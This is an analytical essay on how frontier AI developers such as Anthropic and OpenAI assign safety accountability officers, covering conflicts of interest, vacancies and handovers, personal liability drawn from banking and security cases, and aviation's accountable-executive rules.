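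Money may matter less to these people than one would expect from the sums involved. A person with $4 billion can already buy almost anything, and the founders could have chosen a less worrying product. Amodei, the chief executive, paused releases in November, less than two weeks after the company went public, even though he has at least as many reasons as Kaplan to worry about the share price. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

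Still, Anthropic does not rely on good character elsewhere. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company designed the Trust to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic also bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, and everyone above them in their own organisation's reporting line, from having a financial interest in the company. This ban would exclude an academic with a few thousand dollars of Anthropic shares, but it does not stop a co-founder with $20 billion of them from approving a Risk Report.

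### How to reduce the conflict

The simplest remedy is to give the officer no other executive job. The chief science officer would then serve as an expert witness, explaining the tests and arguing for the release if it is justified. The company would keep most of the scientist's knowledge, but the officer might have less standing, since a newcomer lacks a co-founder's reputation. The board would have to make up for that by placing the officer among the top executives and backing the first few unpopular decisions. A junior manager with no other duties would also be free of conflicts, but colleagues could easily ignore them.

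Pay also needs fixing, and the remedy depends on who the officer is. For an outside hire who sold any shares on appointment, a fixed salary set by independent directors would be enough. It would make very little difference to a co-founder with $20 billion in shares, since a $1 million salary is 0.005% of that.

Many candidates will expect shares anyway. The company would have to be able to cancel the award as well as defer it. Suppose an officer has $2 million in deferred shares, and a delayed launch would reduce their value by 5%, or $100,000. If the officer would lose the whole award for knowingly approving a release without the promised tests, a 5% chance of discovery would be enough to offset that $100,000. The independent directors, not the chief executive, should decide whether to cancel the award. Otherwise, an officer who stopped a popular launch might lose it on a pretext.

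For a founder, the equivalent would be an irrevocable gift. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic's unusual share structure lets a founder give away 98% of his shares and keep his say over the controlling vote. A co-founder who wanted to be RSO could transfer most of his shares to a charity he did not control, without weakening his position in the company. He would still have his old loyalties and projects, but much less money at stake.

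Recusal, or stepping aside from a particular decision, works best for occasional conflicts. If the officer's spouse founded a company that is about to become a major customer, a deputy can review that contract. Recusal would not work for a chief science officer, who has an interest in nearly every new model. The deputy would make all the important decisions, and so would be doing the officer's job with a lower rank and less protection.

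If a developer insists on keeping a founder in both jobs, it should require a third person to approve the release of its most capable models. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board approval above a certain level of capability. In the invented example, if the officer copied the chief executive's decision but an independent director also had to approve, the share of unsafe releases that went ahead would fall from 40% back to 16%. The director would need to be as good at spotting danger as the other two, which would be hard for someone who may attend only a few meetings a year. A full-time officer with no second job would be more likely to meet that standard.

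## What happens when the officer leaves or the post is empty?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a rule for what happens when the person in charge of its safety commitments leaves. OpenAI had no head of preparedness for about ten months in 2025 and early 2026, and released GPT-5 during that time. Other staff carried on the work, and nobody has shown that the gap made a release more dangerous. But a developer could easily avoid such gaps by naming a deputy in advance. Britain already limits how long a bank can use a stand-in for a senior manager, and requires the bank to brief the successor.

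### OpenAI's heads of preparedness

In its first safety framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates to 18 December 2023, OpenAI set up a Preparedness team to assess catastrophic risks. The job of the team's head was mostly to run tests and plan protections, so the head was not quite an accountability officer. But outsiders associated this post more than any other with the company's promises about catastrophic risk.

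| Period | Head of preparedness | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning |
| July 2024 to late March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | He became an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI |
| Late March 2025 to February 2026 | Nobody | OpenAI divided the work among several teams |
| February to about July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | He reportedly moved to the safety of self-improving AI |
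| Since then | Unclear | Leaders for each type of risk report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety |

The public learned of each departure late or indirectly. The technology news site The Information reported Mądry's move after OpenAI had told its staff. Candela announced his own departure on LinkedIn about three weeks after it happened, according to the AI industry newsletter Obsolete. *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) named Mądry as the previous head and omitted Candela.

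OpenAI was much more open about hiring. On 27 December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised the post on X at $555,000 a year plus shares, and warned that it would be "a stressful job". The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that by early February he had announced Scandinaro, calling him "by far the best candidate". The company may have been looking privately for longer, but the public search took about six weeks, so most of the ten-month gap came before OpenAI advertised the job.

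It is unclear who holds the post now. In July 2026 the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and OpenAI made its safety teams report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) says that Jain became interim head of safety systems. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Fame Systems, a weaker source relaying the newspaper's report, adds that Scandinaro would now work on AI that speeds up its own development.

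OpenAI denies disbanding the team. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The spokesperson did not name a head of preparedness, so Jain seems to be the nearest equivalent, though with a much wider job.

The timing was poor. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in mid-August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in the framework. The person hired to prepare for such a model had reportedly moved to other work about a month earlier.

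### Who did the work during the ten-month gap?

An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that the company had brought "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", the internal committee that reviews releases. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had led the group for two months. The spokesperson said she was in effect running all the governance work, including deciding which protections a model needed. Several teams shared the testing and the work on protections.

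This is a reasonable account of how the duties continued, and Agarwal had started before Candela left. But the change also meant that the group's chair took on more of the work while fewer people oversaw it. Under OpenAI's current framework, the group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and nobody outside the group has the specific job of checking whether it decided correctly.

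OpenAI released several important models during the gap, including o3 in April, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.2 in December. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, and treated it as the company's first product with High capability in biology and chemistry. It published safety reports for these models, so testing continued.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, about three weeks after Candela left the post of head of preparedness. It published no safety report with the release, on the grounds that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A head of preparedness might have objected, but OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the safety report for it, while Candela still held the post. The two cases suggest that the company's habits mattered at least as much as the vacancy.

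The day after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update but criticised it for dropping a promise to test versions of models given extra training in dangerous subjects. The spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework, but he had left the role by the time it was published. OpenAI had not publicly named a successor, and whoever took over his duties had to defend a change they may not have proposed.

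A former employee told Obsolete that it was hard to tell from inside OpenAI "what we had promised, if we had done it", or who was working on it. This is one person's view, but these are the things a new head would most need to find out in the first week.

### Anthropic's handover

Anthropic handled its one known change of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) better. When Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish in October 2024, the company announced both names along with a new version of its policy. The post does not appear to have been empty between them, and McCandlish stayed at the company, so Kaplan could ask him about old decisions.

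At the same time, Anthropic published its list of first-year shortfalls and concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. The list would have made a useful handover note, though Anthropic did not present it as one. For example, the company admitted that evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin its policy required. A new officer who did not know this could have approved the next round of tests in the mistaken belief that they would establish that margin.

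The next handover might go less smoothly. Anthropic promises to "maintain the position of RSO", which presumably rules out abolishing it, but sets no limit on how long it can be empty and names no deputy. The RSO and the chief executive jointly approve Risk Reports, so a vacancy could mean that nobody can approve one, or that the chief executive can do so alone. The two must also propose changes to the policy together, so on a strict reading the company could not propose a rule for vacancies until it had filled the post.

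At OpenAI, the chief executive can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group, so releases can continue even if its chair or all its members resign.

### Eight months without a chief risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer (CRO) for about eight months of the year before it failed. The previous CRO gave up the role in April 2022, and a new one started around the beginning of January 2023. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. American rules required a bank of its size to have a CRO but did not limit how long the post could be vacant.

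In its April 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve notes the vacancy as part of the bank's weak risk management. It mainly blames managers for not controlling basic interest-rate and withdrawal risks, and directors for not holding them to account. It also criticises its own supervisors for acting too slowly.

Also in April 2022, the bank's model showed too much risk from rising interest rates, so the bank changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits. The measured risk fell, although the bank still owned the same bonds. A good chief risk officer should have challenged that change, so the empty post can seem to be at fault.

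But the bank had bought many of those bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a CRO, and had repeatedly broken its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. When the post fell vacant, interest rates were already rising, and a new officer could only have argued for selling bonds at a loss or paying for protection. Nobody can know whether the bank would have listened. The long vacancy may also have reflected the directors' lack of concern about risk, since directors who cared more would probably have filled the post sooner. The safer lesson for a developer is that an eight-month gap removes someone who might object, though nobody can tell how much the objection would matter.

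### Britain's stand-ins and handover notes

British financial firms can let someone without regulatory approval stand in for a senior manager for up to 12 weeks, if the absence is temporary or they could not reasonably have foreseen it. Finding a permanent replacement and getting them approved can easily take longer, so in July 2025 the regulators proposed a looser rule as part of reforms that began to take effect this year. A firm would only have to apply for approval within the 12 weeks, and the stand-in could continue until the regulator decided.

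The Financial Conduct Authority also requires banks and the larger firms under the regime to take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information they need, including unresolved or possible rule breaches and any concerns the regulators have raised. The regulator wants the material to include opinions and priorities as well as facts. A successor who receives only old board papers may have all the information and still miss a problem that is about to become serious.

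### What a developer's rule would need

A developer's rule should apply whenever someone gives up the post, even if they stay at the company. Mądry and Candela moved to other jobs at OpenAI, and Scandinaro reportedly did too. A rule that applied only to people who left the company would not have covered any of them.

The board should appoint a deputy before the post falls vacant. The deputy should attend release reviews, see the same test results as the officer and have no part in running research. An acting officer who wants the permanent job may hesitate to annoy the chief executive, so the independent directors should also make the permanent appointment. Twelve weeks would be a sensible limit for the acting period, given how quickly OpenAI found Scandinaro once it advertised the job.

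The company should publish the change within a few days and name the acting officer. Listed American companies must already report the departure of a chief executive or finance chief within four business days, but that rule would not normally cover a safety officer unless they were also among the best-paid executives. The notice need not give reasons, since they may be private or medical.

The handover record should list every open commitment. For an officer who leaves on 1 June, part of it might look like this:

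| Commitment or question | Due | Position on 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the next risk report | 30 June | The cyberattack chapter is waiting for results from an outside laboratory |
| Retest models after major updates | Continuing | Product staff plan an update on 12 June, and I have not decided whether it counts as major |
| Limit staff access to model weights | 1 May | Late, with two exceptions that expire on 15 June |
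| Investigate a complaint that evaluators ended a test early | None | Two interviews remain, and the person who complained wants to stay anonymous |

The officer should update this record every month, because someone who falls ill or loses their job in a dispute may not have time to write it before leaving.

The independent directors should also interview the departing officer without other executives present. They could ask which commitment the company is most likely to break next, and whether anyone had pressed the officer to change a finding. The officer must be free to answer. Anthropic already promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage former staff from raising safety concerns in public, and former staff should be just as free to raise them with its board.

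While the post is empty, the company should not weaken any safety commitment. Otherwise, executives could wait for an officer to leave and then remove the promises the officer had defended. The company could still correct errors or add protections.

### Could one resignation stop a launch?

The rule also needs a default for releases while the post is empty. If the chief executive can approve models alone, they have a reason not to fill the post. If all releases stop, the officer can block a launch by resigning, and a rival could delay one by hiring the officer just before it. Companies do recruit each other's safety staff, as OpenAI did with Scandinaro.

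A deputy solves most of this problem. If the officer resigns on 1 June and a launch is due on 20 June, the deputy takes over the same day with the same power to approve or refuse. The launch can go ahead on time if the deputy is satisfied with the evidence. If the post is still empty after 12 weeks, an independent director would also have to agree to each release. This keeps the company working but gives the board a reason to finish the search for a new officer.

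A developer would stop releases only if it had neither an officer nor a deputy, and the halt should cover only new models that could do severe harm. Customers could keep using existing models, and engineers could still fix a security fault or strengthen a filter. The board could end the halt by appointing an acting officer, perhaps within days.

That could still cost a company a large contract because two people happened to leave in the same month, even if the model was safe. But Anthropic has already accepted a delay without any such rule. Its chief executive wrote on 30 November 2026, as Eadicicco reported, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. If both people had resigned because they thought the tests were inadequate, the directors would need a few days to find that out before the launch.

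The halt might also tempt a company to appoint the first agreeable person it could find. The independent directors would have to resist this, which would be easier if they had already chosen a good deputy. A developer that considers this too risky could name two deputies, which would require little more than some extra time in meetings.

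## Should the officer be personally liable?

An accountability officer should be personally liable for lying about safety tests or hiding their results. An officer who ignores a clear warning should lose their job and some pay. But an honest decision that turns out badly should not lead to a fine or a lawsuit, because risk estimates in AI are so uncertain that even good judgment will sometimes end in harm. American courts and regulators have come fairly close to this. In the best-known recent cases against compliance, risk and security officers, the only criminal conviction was for concealment, and most of the large fines for weak performance were reduced or eliminated.

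### What an officer could lose today

There are four kinds of personal liability, and each could reach an officer at an American AI developer in some circumstances.

- Dismissal or lost pay needs no new law. A developer can put the terms in the officer's contract, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published any.
- A regulator's fine or ban is unlikely for breaking a safety commitment, because the state AI laws penalise only the company. Securities law is the main exception. If a listed company misleads investors, the SEC can sue the people responsible and ask a court to bar them from running listed companies.
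- Civil damages could follow if investors sued over a false statement, or if shareholders sued on the company's behalf because the officer had knowingly neglected the job.
- A criminal conviction is possible under general laws against fraud, obstruction and lying to federal agencies. An officer who deliberately gave government testers a false result could go to prison, whether or not the company had broken its safety framework.

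Anthropic became subject to securities law when it went public in November 2026, as other listed developers already were. A claim about safety testing could matter to investors if a failed test would delay an important product.

### Four cases

| Officer | Main accusation | Largest penalty ordered | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Haider, compliance chief at MoneyGram | Weak controls against fraud and money laundering | $1 million | $250,000 and a three-year ban from similar jobs |
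| David Julian, chief auditor at Wells Fargo | Weak audits and too few warnings | $7 million | $100,000 |
| Paul McLinko, audit director at Wells Fargo | The same, and too little independence | $1.5 million | $50,000 |
| Claudia Russ Anderson, a risk officer at Wells Fargo | Weak challenge, and misleading examiners | $10 million and an industry ban | No fine, and a duty to show the settlement to any bank that hires her |
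| Joe Sullivan, security chief at Uber | Concealing a data breach | $50,000 and three years' probation | Conviction and sentence stand |
| Tim Brown, security chief at SolarWinds | Misleading investors about security | None | The SEC dropped the case |

Haider, the chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram, left in 2008. The government said he had enabled a $128 million telemarketing fraud. Bethencourt's *US Treasury Department Settles with Former MoneyGram Compliance Chief* says he had failed to overcome the sales division's resistance to punishing suspicious outlets. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency, fined him $1 million in 2014 and settled for $250,000 in 2017, according to Steptoe's *Former MoneyGram CCO Settles with FinCEN and US Attorney’s Office*. Even the smaller sum was apparently FinCEN's largest penalty on an individual, according to Crowell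 & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017). The Justice Department's *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement of Bank Secrecy Act Suit* describes the claims as failing to ensure an effective anti-money-laundering programme and timely reports of suspicious activity, so the case was about weak performance rather than lies to investigators.

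The Wells Fargo case involved both failure to escalate problems and alleged deception. Under pressure to meet sales targets, branch staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, brought charges in 2020. Its decisions five years later, summarised in OCC (2025), found that three officers had failed to escalate problems within the bank. The OCC accused only one of them, Russ Anderson, who oversaw risk in the branch business, of giving examiners false or incomplete information. She allegedly told them that "no one loses their job because they did not meet sales goals", according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. She denied the allegations. The other two officers, both auditors, settled without admitting the allegations against them, according to Inman's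 *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025).

The OCC dropped her fine in October 2025, shortly before a federal appeals court was due to hear her case. It still maintains that every action it brought was justified. The retired judge who heard the cases inside the agency speculated that the OCC had expected to lose on appeal, since federal courts have become less friendly to such proceedings. If so, the decision to drop the fine is weak evidence about whether she misled anyone. Her employer's penalties remained. The bank had fired her in early 2017, and the OCC noted that she had lost millions of dollars in pay.

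Sullivan's conviction was entirely about concealment. In October 2016, hackers downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people from Uber's systems. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating a similar breach from 2014, and Sullivan had testified in that investigation. He and colleagues did not report the new breach, according to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). Uber paid the hackers $100,000 to sign an agreement that passed the theft off as security research. Sullivan then approved statements to the FTC that the company's data was encrypted, and told Uber's new chief executive that the hackers had not downloaded any data.

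A jury convicted Uber's former security officer in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. Business Law Today's *Current Month (March 2025)* (2025) gives the sentence, and MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal in June 2026. The breach itself was not his crime, and he would probably have no criminal record if he had reported it promptly.

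The SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company, and Brown in October 2023, after hackers used the company's software to break into its customers' systems. A judge dismissed most of the case the following July. The surviving claim concerned a detailed description of security practices on the company's website. According to Fenwick's *SEC v. SolarWinds*, the company had posted it for customers before selling shares to the public, but the judge ruled that it could count as a statement to investors because it was still online afterwards.

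The SEC permanently dropped the case in November 2025, "in the exercise of its discretion", before any court had decided whether Brown had misled anyone. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) adds that the decision does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds* reports that the two sides had told the court in July that they had reached a settlement, and that the SEC's new enforcement director signed the dismissal herself.

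This is the closest parallel to AI. Anthropic published its first safety framework for policymakers, customers and researchers, three years before it went public. Investors can now read the current version too. If Anthropic's accountability officer learned that the company no longer ran a test described there and left the description online, the officer could be personally liable, as could the company.

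### Guilty without knowing

The American responsible corporate officer doctrine lets courts hold people who control a business activity liable for failing to prevent subordinates' offences, even if they were unaware of any wrongdoing, so the officer would not need to know about the missing test. Petrin (2012) criticises the doctrine in *Circumscribing the “Prosecutor’s Ticket to Tag the Elite”*.

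The responsible corporate officer doctrine grew out of the federal food and drug law of 1938. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a company that had shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs. Justice Murphy dissented because there was no evidence that the president had known about the shipments or taken part in them.

John Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses. He said he had relied on his staff to keep the warehouses clean. Prosecutors answered that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had warned him in 1970 about conditions at another warehouse, so he had reason to doubt that his staff were coping. The Supreme Court restored his conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975).

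The doctrine is less harsh than it sounds. According to WilmerHale's *The Crime of Doing Nothing*, the trial judge told the jury that Park's title was not enough to convict him, and that he must have had "authority and responsibility" over the situation. An officer can also argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Under a later ruling published by the FDA, he must produce some evidence of this, and the government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it.

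Nobody can use the doctrine against an AI officer for a skipped test today, because no American AI law creates an offence like the one in Park's case. Legislators who want to extend it to AI should consider that experts disagree about how much help with biology makes a model too dangerous to release, whereas everyone agrees that a food warehouse should not have rats, and people have known for centuries how to get rid of them.

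The doctrine would also give candidates a reason to avoid having power in the role. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who can refuse to approve a Risk Report, would find it much harder to claim to be powerless than one of OpenAI's advisers would. That difference is fair to both, but a nervous candidate might ask the company to remove the veto before taking the job, and some chief executives would gladly agree.

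### The duty of oversight

Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, including Anthropic, an officer's liability depends on what the officer knew and did. Since 1996, Delaware courts have recognised that directors have a duty of oversight. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them the information they need, and they must not consciously ignore red flags.

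The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) extended this duty to officers. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and committed some of it himself. The judge held that officers must gather information about their own area, deal with red flags there, and report them to more senior officers or the board. If a problem is serious enough, officers may have to report it even when it is outside their area.

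An accountability officer would have this duty. The judge cited a precedent involving an airline, where a safety director had told officers about faulty maintenance and they had allegedly done nothing. The appeals court in that case wrote that "lives are on the line". An officer who received three reports that a virus test was broken, understood them and approved the release anyway could face a similar claim.

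But the claimant has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Later that year, another judge ruled that the bar is no lower for officers than for directors, according to The D&O Diary's *Delaware Court High Barrier for Oversight Claims Against Officers* (2023). In August 2026, a judge dismissed claims brought against 25 current and former Boeing directors and officers after an accident involving a door on one of the company's planes. The allegations did not support an inference of bad faith, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*.

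The board also normally decides whether the company sues. Fairhurst escaped the lawsuit for this reason a few weeks after losing the argument about his duty, according to Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's Former Executive from Potential Caremark Liability* (2023). At an AI developer, directors who had wanted a model released would be reluctant to sue the officer who approved it, because a trial would reveal what they had known.

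Bankruptcy changes this because someone else takes over the company's claims. Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes a 2025 ruling that let most claims against a failed drug company's former directors and officers go ahead. If an AI disaster bankrupted its developer, the officer could face a determined claimant for the first time. But any damages would compensate the company and its creditors, so victims would benefit only if they were creditors.

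### Can the officer prevent the breach?

The argument for personal liability assumes that the officer can prevent the breach, will respond to the threat of punishment, and cannot pass the cost to someone else. All three are doubtful, though much less so for lying than for other failures.

Haider's case shows the gap between formal and practical power. He admitted that he had the authority to set a policy for cutting off or disciplining outlets, according to Sidley's *Former CCO of MoneyGram Settles* (2017). But the outlets brought in revenue, and the sales division wanted to keep them. Perhaps he should have taken the dispute to the board, though he might have lost there too.

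An AI officer with a veto could face the same problem if the chief executive can dismiss anyone who uses it. Punishing the officer for failing to stop a release would be fair only if the company had given them the authority to stop it, early access to test results and protection from dismissal. No leading developer has publicly promised all three.

Even an officer without such powers can refuse to sign a false statement. Sullivan might not have been able to prevent the breach at Uber, but he could certainly have described it accurately to the new chief executive.

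### Will the threat change what the officer does?

A threat deters poorly when it is distant and unlikely. Haider settled nine years after he left MoneyGram, and the Wells Fargo cases ended about nine years after the conduct. In that time, an AI developer will replace the disputed model many times. Losing a bonus the following spring is a smaller penalty, but an officer deciding whether to delay a launch is more likely to think about it.

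Personal liability may also lead the officer to keep worse records. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the case would discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses. Suppose an evaluator wants to warn in a memo that a cyberattack test is too easy. An officer who expects the memo to appear in court might suggest a phone call instead. Nobody could then look up the warning before the next release.

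There is little survey evidence on how liability affects such officers, and most of it comes from Britain. Some firms in the British regulator's 2020 survey were unsure how much they had to document, which suggests that officers will write too much to protect themselves. The SolarWinds case raised the opposite fear, that they would write too little. Both reactions are plausible, and which one occurs will depend on whether the paperwork is a defence for the officer or mainly evidence for the other side.

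A developer can influence whether an officer documents weaknesses or stays silent about them. It could require a signed factual record for every important release and promise never to punish someone for documenting a weakness they then try to fix. The promise would not bind a prosecutor or an investor's lawyer, but a prompt and honest record would usually help the officer with them too.

Personal liability may lead good candidates to refuse the job. Few people understand both dangerous capability tests and how to argue with a chief executive, and they can earn a great deal elsewhere. The OCC ordered Russ Anderson to pay a $10 million fine, and she told American Banker that she and her husband had feared bankruptcy. That fine equals 18 years of the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness, but only 0.05% of the stake of an Anthropic co-founder with $20 billion in shares.

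Any fine should depend on the officer's income and wealth. Britain's regulators already use a share of income as the starting point for fines, but they still heard complaints that their regime put off foreign recruits. A ban from similar posts would matter more to a billionaire than almost any fine, though no AI regulator can impose such a ban.

### Who pays in the end?

Companies commonly promise to indemnify their officers. Delaware law allows a company to pay an officer's legal costs, and often a judgment or fine, if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. The company can pay the lawyers as the case proceeds and ask for the money back if the officer turns out not to qualify.

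When shareholders sue on the company's behalf, the company can cover the officer's legal costs in some cases but not the damages, because it would be paying them to itself. But it can buy directors' and officers' insurance that covers the damages. Insurers usually exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a final court ruling, so they may still pay when a case settles. Since most cases settle, an officer will rarely suffer a serious personal financial loss from an oversight claim.

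Insurance weakens the threat of personal liability, but removing it entirely would be worse. Insurance paid the lawyers for Russ Anderson and the two auditors. Their defence probably cost many tens of millions of dollars in total, and possibly more than $100 million. Few honest officers could afford a fraction of that. Without insurance, an innocent person might have to settle and accept a ruined reputation because settling was cheaper than a trial.

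The developer should pay for the officer's legal defence, whatever the accusation, until a court or regulator has decided the case. It should not reimburse a fine for deliberate lying or concealment, and it should reclaim the legal costs if a final ruling finds that the officer did either. American banking rules already stop banks from reimbursing many regulatory fines. No equivalent rule applies to AI developers, but they could write one into the officer's contract and publish it.

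### Would the officer become a scapegoat?

Sullivan's case partly supports this fear. He told Uber's chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed the "contract", but prosecutors charged Sullivan, not Kalanick. A reasonable explanation is that Sullivan was the one who dealt with the FTC and misled the next chief executive. Still, security chiefs could easily conclude that the person who handles the paperwork takes the blame.

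Wells Fargo is a partial counterexample. John Stumpf, the former chief executive, paid $17.5 million, while the bank's chief risk officer paid $1.25 million. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch business and was Russ Anderson's boss, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. The people who ran the business were penalized more heavily than the people who were supposed to challenge them, which seems right.

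The MoneyGram case is harder to judge. A compliance chief who gives in to the sales division has failed at an important part of the job. But if he pays a fine while the sales managers keep their bonuses, future sales managers will have little reason to stop resisting compliance.

When someone else has the power to decide, the best way to protect the officer is to have their duty end once they have clearly objected. Suppose the head of evaluation reports that a test was broken, and the officer tells the chief executive and the independent directors in writing that the release should wait. If the chief executive goes ahead anyway, he or she should answer for that decision, and the officer should be safe from dismissal, lost pay and any claim by the company.

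An officer could abuse this protection by objecting to everything, so an objection should identify the commitment at risk and the missing evidence. It should also protect only people who had no veto. At Anthropic, an RSO who wrote a memo raising concerns and then approved the Risk Report could not reasonably claim to have been overruled.

### Lies, ignored warnings and bad outcomes

False statements are the easiest failure to judge when risks are uncertain, because the court has to decide what the officer said, whether it was true and what the officer knew, but not how dangerous the model was. Knowledge can be very hard to prove, as the trial of Richard Scrushy showed, but emails and test logs can provide the proof. Courts can judge deliberately hiding a result in the same way. A regulator's fine and a ban would suit most such cases, with prosecution for officers who deceive investigators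 or the public about a serious danger.

Liability for false statements gives people a reason to say less, so it works well only if the company has to answer specific questions about each release.

Liability for ignoring a warning is harder to judge. Evaluators raise many concerns before a launch, and an officer who stopped for all of them would never approve anything. After a disaster, the one warning that proved correct will seem obvious, even if the officer also received 40 about things that never happened. Delaware's bad-faith standard protects officers from being judged in hindsight, but it also protects those who were merely lazy.

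The employer can fill that gap. If an officer left a specific, credible warning unread for two weeks, independent directors could cancel part of the officer's deferred pay without having to prove disloyalty. If there were a regulator that applied something like Britain's reasonable steps test, it could go further.

Punishing an officer for bad outcomes gives the officer a strong reason to find dangers that no rule mentions, and nobody has to investigate the officer's reasoning. But it works best when failures are common enough to show who was careless. Suppose a careful officer approves releases that each have a 1% chance of causing serious harm, while a reckless one accepts a 5% chance. Over 20 releases, the careful officer has about an 18% chance of at least one serious failure, and the reckless one has about a 36% chance of none, so the punishment would often fall on the wrong person.

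The problem gets worse when catastrophes are rarer and larger. If the careful officer accepts a risk of one in 1,000 per release and the reckless one accepts one in 100, the reckless officer has an 82% chance of getting through 20 releases without a disaster. If a disaster does happen, no individual could pay for more than a tiny part of the harm. The company earns the revenue from the release and can buy far more insurance, so it is a much better source of compensation for victims.

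## Is one officer better than a committee, the chief executive or an outside checker?

A single officer is probably the best of the four at making sure somebody notices a missing test and deals with it before a launch. But a chief executive can pay for more safety work, a committee knows more, and the public is more likely to believe an outside evaluator who reports a problem. The officer's main weakness is that the company only has to win over one person.

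Nobody seems to have compared these arrangements directly at AI companies. The evidence comes from aviation, internal audit, a 2023 survey, a few months of experience with outside evaluators at Anthropic, and two decisions in late 2026 to hold models back.

### Why airlines name the person who controls the money

Every American airline must name an accountable executive, usually its chief executive. *Safety Management Systems* (2025), a set of rules from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires this person to have final authority over the airline's operations, control their funding and staffing, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety.

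Control of the budget matters because safety problems are often expensive to fix. If too few mechanics work the night shift and they start missing cracks, the airline has to hire more mechanics or fly fewer planes. A safety manager can recommend these changes but can't approve them, so it would be unfair to blame the manager if nothing changed. It would be fairer to blame the executive who turned down the request, since that executive controls the budget.

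The FAA met objections when it proposed that each airline have one executive accountable for its safety management system. According to *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), the aircraft maker Bombardier wanted to divide the tasks among several executives, and three airline associations wanted the safety manager to be responsible for putting the system in place. The FAA insisted on "a single, identifiable person" to keep top managers closely involved in safety. It had also planned to require one safety representative below that executive, but accepted that a team could do the job if its members had direct access to the executive.

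Aviation rules therefore require one named person at the top and let the number of safety managers vary. Anthropic has done almost the reverse by creating a single specialist post whose holder shares the final decision. OpenAI is closer to an airline, because its chief executive decides and accepts the remaining risk.

A chief executive is the right person to fix some broken commitments. If evaluators make only 200 of the 500 attempts they promised at a cyberattack task because another team is using the computers, an accountability officer can complain or delay the launch, but the chief executive can give them the computers that afternoon.

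But an airline's executive also answers to a regulator. The FAA can demand the data that show the safety system works, and airlines must keep the results of their safety monitoring for at least five years. Every six months, aircraft makers must send the FAA a summary of confidential reports from employees. In the United States, nobody supervises the chief executive of an AI developer this closely. A plane crash leads to an investigation, whereas outsiders may never find out that an AI company skipped a test.

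Aviation offers a good argument for naming the chief executive but little proof that it works, because it is hard to tell how much the named executive contributes to airline safety. The FAA identified 123 accidents between 2001 and 2010 whose causes a safety management system could have mitigated, but that system includes hazard reports, audits and training as well as the executive. The agency estimated the system's benefits over ten years at $105 million to $242 million and its costs at $135 million, excluding the cost of fixing the problems that airlines found.

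### Committees and auditors

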